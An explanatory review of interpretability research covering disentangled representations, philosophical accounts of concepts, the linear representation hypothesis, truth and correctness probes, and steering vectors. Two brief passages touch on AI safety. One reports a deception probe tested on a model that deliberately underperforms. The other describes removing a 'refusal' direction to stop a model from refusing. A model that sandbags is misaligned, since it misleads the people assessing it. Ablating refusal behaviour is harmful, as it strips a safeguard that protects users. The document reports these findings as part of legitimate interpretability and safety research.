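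In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the original researchers, kept the wiring unchanged and added a second network. In one version, the second network tries to compress each neuron's activation pattern over the whole picture into two numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network's loss rises with the reconstruction error, which pushes it to draw the butterfly using patterns that compress well. Successful runs produced more symmetric neurons than ordinary training did, but results varied with the random starting weights, and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate.

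They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With a standard penalty on large weights, the median network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the best version of the second network cut this to 8,000. In some set-ups, a second network with fixed random weights also cut the median, to as little as 33,000 steps. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from limiting how much the activations can vary.

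These results weaken any claim that gradient descent can't produce orderly representations. But a pattern that compresses well isn't necessarily factored. As Kumar and colleagues note, the most compact description of one skull doesn't have to include a separate control for its mouth.

### Rotating size and colour

The theoretical paper *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) links fractured representations to a more general problem with training on prediction error, which does not distinguish between internal structures that give the same correct outputs, even if they would respond differently to an intervention. This explains why training can produce a fractured representation, but not why gradient descent so often produces one.

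The problem is easiest to see in a generator with two latents. Suppose it draws balls, with s for size and c for colour, from blue to red. Each is drawn independently from a standard bell curve, so the probability density of a pair is

p(s, c) = (1/2π) e^(−(s² + c²)/2)

This depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so rotating the space leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new latents:

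u = (s + c)/√2

v = (c − s)/√2

| Ball | s | c | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger, average colour | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Average size, redder | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Larger and redder | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Raising u makes the ball larger and redder, and raising v makes it smaller and redder, so neither variable controls only size or only colour. Like size (s) and colour (c), u and v are still independent and follow the same bell curve, because u² + v² = s² + c².

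If g is the original decoder, a new one can undo the rotation before drawing:

g′(u, v) = g((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2)

The two generators produce every picture with exactly the same probability, so someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which generator made them, no matter how many they see. The same is true for any angle, not just 45 degrees.

Unlike the trained skull network, the rotated generator is easy to repair. Anyone who knows the angle can change size alone by moving along a diagonal. But nobody can tell from the pictures what the angle is, or that size and colour are the right factors.

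### The theorem and 12,000 models

Researchers call a code disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one latent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem isn't limited to bell curves. Take any two or more independent factors z whose joint density is the product of their separate densities. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere

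∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j

The function f turns the original factors z into new factors f(z), and a small change to any original factor changes all of the new ones. A decoder that first reverses f generates the same pictures from f(z) as the original decoder generates from z. A code that is disentangled for z must be entangled for f(z), and we cannot tell from the pictures which set of factors to prefer.

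If size and colour are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their possible combinations fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes a diamond. A rotation alone therefore can't mix the two factors and preserve their distribution. But one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate the result and then reverse the stretching. The two new values are again spread evenly between −1 and 1, but each now depends on both size and colour.

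The theorem covers methods that make no assumptions about the data or the model. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors anyway. To test how reliably this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven datasets of simple pictures, such as toy cars and coloured shapes, whose true factors they knew. On each dataset, they used six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, with six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random starts for each strength.

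On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and random starts explained the rest. A run with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings because it had a better random start.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, even using reconstruction error and similar measures. When they used labels to choose settings on one dataset and applied those settings to another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably reduce the number of examples a classifier needed to learn. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better-disentangled codes might still be useful.

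### What can make the answer unique

With more information or stronger assumptions, researchers can sometimes recover the factors uniquely, apart from their order, direction and scale. The most direct way is to label some pictures with their size and colour, but this requires people to choose the factors in advance.

Pairs of pictures can take the place of labels. If two pictures show balls of the same colour but different sizes, only s differs in the original code, while both u and v differ in the rotated code. Training that allows only one latent to differ within such a pair therefore rules out the rotation. Someone still has to arrange or recognise the pairs, and if the lighting changes along with the size, the code may encode the two as one factor.

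Data from several environments can help without any labels. For the rotated latents, the covariance, which is zero when two quantities are independent, is

Cov(u, v) = (Var(c) − Var(s))/2

In the original collection both variances are 1, so the covariance is 0. Suppose that in a second collection the variance of size is 4, while the variance of colour is still 1. The covariance becomes −1.5, so u and v are no longer independent, but s and c still are. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at 0 and the second collection would not have helped. The method therefore needs environments that affect the factors differently, factors that stay independent in each environment, and a single decoder that works for all of them. Ruling out curved mixtures as well as rotations requires stronger conditions. Locatello and colleagues point to work by Hyvarinen and Morioka that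 uses changes over time in a similar way.

Researchers can also assume that the decoder is linear. If the factors are independent and don't follow bell curves, the original axes are then the only ones that keep them independent. In the diamond, u can reach its maximum of 1.41 only when v is 0, so u and v can't be independent. Sparse autoencoders rely instead on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

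Assumptions such as linearity have to be true of the data. A linear decoder is a poor model of pictures because a growing ball covers new pixels rather than brightening every pixel in proportion. A method that wrongly assumes linearity may still return a single answer whose factors don't correspond to the ball's size or colour.

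## What would make a direction or region in a latent space a concept

A researcher can find a direction for smiling by labelling a few thousand generated faces as smiling or not smiling, fitting a flat boundary between the two groups in the generator's latent space, and taking the direction perpendicular to that boundary. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024) describes this method using the colour blue, where adding the direction to any point should give a bluer picture. Kwon and colleagues instead found their smile edit in h-space by optimising it with CLIP.

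Whether such a direction is the concept of smiling depends on what a concept is. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) defines a concept as any interpretable, high-level property, such as wearing a hat or being yellow, so smiling easily qualifies. Philosophers and psychologists usually set stricter requirements, but they disagree about what those should be.

### A smile under different accounts of concepts

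Peter Gärdenfors proposed in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that a property such as red is a region in a space with meaningful dimensions, here hue, saturation and brightness. Distance in the space matches how different two colours look. Such a region should be convex, so if two shades are red, every shade on the straight line between them is red too. A richer concept such as dog combines regions from several spaces, such as those for shape, size and sound.

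A linear probe meets the convexity requirement automatically. If two activations score above the probe's threshold, so does every weighted average of them, even if the probe was trained on random labels. The harder test is whether points halfway between two smiling faces decode into smiling faces, and whether expressions that people find similar lie close together. Schaerf cites a comparable test on colours, whose layout matched human perception in StyleGAN, an older type of image generator, but not in diffusion models. A smile direction in a diffusion model could therefore control how much a face smiles and still fail Gärdenfors's test.

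Someone also has to establish what the dimensions mean. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) counts conceptual-space models among those whose parts people can interpret. For example, such a model might have a variable for brightness that runs from dark to bright. Individual neurons in an ordinary network may have no such meaning.

In prototype theory, membership in a concept is a matter of degree, and typical members are the best examples. The smile direction also has degrees, since a larger edit gives a broader smile. But a broader smile isn't always a better example of a smile, and a large enough edit produces a grotesque grin. An experimenter could ask people to rate how good an example each picture is, then check whether the ratings follow position along the direction. Language models' similarity scores match human typicality ratings poorly,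 which gives little reason to expect a good match here.

Philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom tie a concept to its role in reasoning. Someone who has the concept of a smile can infer that a smiling person is probably pleased, and can withdraw that inference on learning that a photographer asked for the smile. A model that only generates faces fails this test because it makes no inferences. Moving along its smile direction may raise the cheeks along with the mouth, but that only requires information about how smiling faces look. A model that also answers questions is a better candidate. Researchers could test it by adding the smile direction while it processes a neutral face, then asking whether the person seems happy and whether the picture would suit a condolence card.

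Other accounts require concepts to recombine. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and that networks without symbols don't guarantee this. Under Gareth Evans's similar generality constraint, a person who can think that Anna is smiling and that Ben is tall can also think that Ben is smiling. Kwon and colleagues' edit partly meets this requirement, because it transfers between faces and combines with other edits. A stricter test would be to make only one person smile in a picture of two. Adding one vector to the whole picture can't specify who smiles, so the model also needs a way to attach the smile to a person. How networks represent such structure is an open question, according to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024).

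### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal account, a direction means "smile" because smiles make it active. Fodor showed in 1987 why this isn't enough, and Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren apply his argument to machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in poor light. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "dog or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Even without errors, the causal account can't single out the dog as what the state means, because the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause the state.

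Suppose that a direction in an image model is active for dogs and for a shaggy rug. The rug is an error if the direction means "dog", but not if it means "dog-like texture". More photographs of dogs won't show which meaning is right, since they all contain dog-like texture. A probe's accuracy on rugs won't show this either, unless there is an independent reason to count the rug as a mistake.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argue that a state represents what evolution or development gave it the function of indicating. A frog's prey detector can therefore misfire by responding to something that isn't prey. Neural networks didn't evolve, and Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises a doubt about relying on history at all. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, whose states would mean nothing on this view because they have no history. Nicholas Shea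 accepts this for the copy's first moments, but argues that its states acquire content as it learns from success and failure. Landau and Keren suggest that a network's states could acquire content through training in a similar way.

If a direction responds to both dogs and shaggy rugs, whether it has the function of indicating dogs or texture depends on how the model was trained. A classifier trained on labelled photographs incurred a higher loss whenever it called a rug a dog, so the direction plausibly has the function of indicating dogs. A denoiser's loss comes from errors in the picture, and it has to produce shaggy fibres on both dogs and rugs, so in that model the direction may well have the function of indicating texture.

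Researchers can measure some of this history. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia language models through training and calculated how strongly the loss depended on the directions that probes used for 12 properties, such as part of speech. They corrected for what a probe could achieve by memorising words. For 11 of the properties in one model and 9 in the other, this dependence peaked before the probe's steepest improvement. The result suggests that the directions helped with prediction during training, which a probe on the finished model can't show, but it doesn't establish what the directions mean.

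Landau and Keren also stress how later parts of the system use a state. If the direction becomes active for the rug and the generator then adds an ear or a tail, the later layers are treating the rug as a dog, but if they add only fur, the direction was wrongly labeled "dog."

The same test works for smiles. In posed portraits, smiles may often come with visible teeth, so the direction might represent "smile", "bared teeth" or some mixture. Researchers could test whether closed-mouth smiles and toothy grimaces each activate it, then add it to a face with a scarf over the mouth. The eyes should narrow and the cheeks should rise if the direction represents "smile", but if it represents "teeth", either nothing should change or teeth may appear on the scarf. Even a perfect result would support only "face in the shape of a smile", because a face generator's training would have been the same if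 people smiled when they were sad.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most research on concept directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known form, from Elhage and colleagues in 2022, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes an activation h as a sum of such directions:

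h = b + Σ_j α_j v_j

Here b is a constant, v_j is the direction for one feature and α_j is how much of that feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that share the name. The strong version is that all features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. A third version, from Park and colleagues, concerns pairs that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". In this version, all pairs for the same concept differ within one shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

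Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Increasing one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made it write about the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers have found directions for sentiment, gender, plurals and translation. But a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on choosing the right feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

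The strong version is false if the circles that represent days and months count as features, as Engels and colleagues argue. Even the weak version seems to hold only for some relations. In two language models, researchers found linear representations of relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because one can always look for another feature. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, exact feature and dataset for each claim. They also note that the best-known mathematical results apply only to the last layer.

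Assessments of the hypothesis vary with the version people have in mind. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* calls it largely confirmed in language models, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it among assumptions that nobody has yet rigorously proved.

Reading a feature and changing it can also require different vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses the features "cat" and "happy" to illustrate this. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". A probe for "cat" has to ignore happiness, so its vector is (1, −1), which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for something that is only happy. But adding the probe's vector to an activation does something odd:

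(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1)

It adds two units of "cat" and removes one of "happy". Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. So evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

#### Directions for truth

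Truth is a good test case because many other properties correlate with it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and found that the activations for true and false statements separated along a line. Changing the activations along such directions made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

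A direction that seems to separate true statements from false ones might only separate likely text from unlikely text, so Marks and Tegmark included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. In two sets of such sentences, truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63 and −0.89). These sets help rule out the possibility that the direction represents probability, but they can't rule out that it represents what is commonly believed, because the researchers deliberately used uncontroversial facts.

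Later work found less unity among truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking the model to judge correctness changed the direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found across 16 models that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites.

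The probe itself may cause these failures. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on a model that underperforms on purpose. The probe scored 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they restricted it to about 14 directions, chosen using examples from the new task, it scored 0.83. The activations contained a more general signal, but the original probe had mixed it with surface features of role-playing. In Fodor's terms, it had learned something like "deceptive or theatrical".

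### The Answer-Basin challenge

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that directions labelled "correctness" or "safety" in question answering mostly track the probability the model assigns to each answer.

A model can give the same answer in many wordings. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to one answer, and its mass is their total probability:

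m(a) = Σ P(y), over all continuations y that give answer a

If "It's 12", "twelve" and a long calculation ending in 12 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the basin for 12, which groups these responses, has a mass of 0.6, their total probability. The hypothesis is that one direction, shared across questions, orders answers by mass once the model has produced them, and that another, at the end of the question, shows how concentrated the mass is on a few answers. In tests on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models, probes for the second direction correctly ordered pairs of new questions by this concentration 63 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

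Correct answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so a probe for correctness might really be a probe for mass. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target. They then used these probes to choose answers to new four-option science questions. The table compares these probes with probes trained on pairs of answers with large differences in mass, and with picking the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability.

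| Correct choices | Wording probability | Large differences in mass | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

Probes trained without any correct answers were almost as good at finding them. In another experiment, the training labels marked correct answers as usual, but some probes were trained only on pairs from questions where the correct answer had more mass, and others only on pairs from questions where it had less. The first group beat the wording baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the second group fell below it.

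Steering showed the same dependence. Yu and colleagues built a vector for Gemma-3-4B by averaging the difference between correct and wrong answers, then added it while the model processed new questions. Adding the vector favoured whichever answer started with more probability mass, whether it was correct or wrong.

#### How far the challenge reaches

The evidence that mass matters is strong, but the tests are biased towards that conclusion in some ways. Yu and colleagues built the steering vector only from questions where the correct answer had more mass, so correctness and mass were confounded. Wrong answers with high mass may also be closer to the truth, in which case a probe trained on them could learn something about correctness. The tests labelled "social bias" and "safety" are quizzes with right and wrong answers, so they don't show what a direction for harmful requests represents.

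One of the paper's results also fits the hypothesis poorly. On school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-3B writing out its reasoning, the probe trained where correct answers had more probability mass chose a correct solution 78.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the probe trained where they had less. If the second probe had only learned to prefer improbable answers, it should have done far worse.

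*Inside-Out*, an earlier paper by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), gives the best reply. They asked three language models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. A linear probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one when they added it to the list. Asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, probably because BMW makes an engine called B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, whereas a probe that tracked only the probability of generating an answer would have ranked it near the bottom.

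Part of this gap may come from the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half of the conclusions didn't. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96. But the model's preference for "yes" over "no" was also stronger for valid conclusions, and that alone scored 0.89. In a larger model, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008. The paper also found that ten features of the visible answer text could match or beat probes in the usual set-up, where the model writes its own answers. Claims that a probe has found hidden knowledge therefore need to compare the probe with what can be predicted from the output alone.

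Mass therefore probably explains much of what correctness probes detect, but the probability of generation alone can't easily explain Gekhman and colleagues' results. A direction linked with mass may also still have something to do with correctness. A person's sense that an answer is right follows what they believe, even when the belief is false. Similarly, the model mostly gets a question wrong when a wrong answer has more mass, so a direction that meant "correct" could be wrong on the same questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a truthfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept during a conversation, which could happen whether the probe detects mass or what the model treats as correct.

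### What steering can and can't settle

Steering is better evidence than decoding because it tests whether the rest of the network responds to a direction. If adding a vector reliably makes faces smile, later layers must respond to at least part of it. The effect also limits what the vector could represent, since one that added hats would be a poor candidate for "smile".

But the vector contains everything that differed, on average, between the two groups of examples. If the smiling faces were also younger, adding it may make people both smile and look younger, and someone who checks only for smiles will miss the change in age. The effect can also depend on the starting point, as it did when one "correctness" vector favoured wrong answers. Even two successful interventions may not support the same claim. Yao and colleagues discuss a well-known study that added a "refusal" vector to make a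 model refuse requests and, separately, removed everything along that line to stop it refusing. The vector's length matters for the first operation but not for the second, so the study's single "refusal direction" refers to two different objects.

More steering of the same kind won't show which of several possible meanings a direction has. An experiment has to use cases where those meanings would lead to different results, such as a face behind a scarf or a question whose correct answer is improbable.

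A deflationary reader can accept all the successful edits and still reject the word "concept", seeing the smile direction as a useful control whose meaning comes from the labels people give it. Landau and Keren accept "representation" as an engineering term for an internal code, even without an account of what determines its content. The deflationary view is hard to refute for a generator that draws only faces, because "makes the mouth and eyes look like a smile" describes everything the direction does.

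The favourable reader can reply that the same standards raise problems for human concepts too. Philosophers haven't agreed on what makes a human thought a thought about dogs, and a child who calls a fox a dog may still have a concept of dogs. If a direction transfers to new cases, combines with others and affects later processing in the right way, calling it a partial concept is more informative about the model than calling it a label. This view is more convincing if the same direction affects how a model draws a smile, recognises one and answers questions about why someone is smiling.
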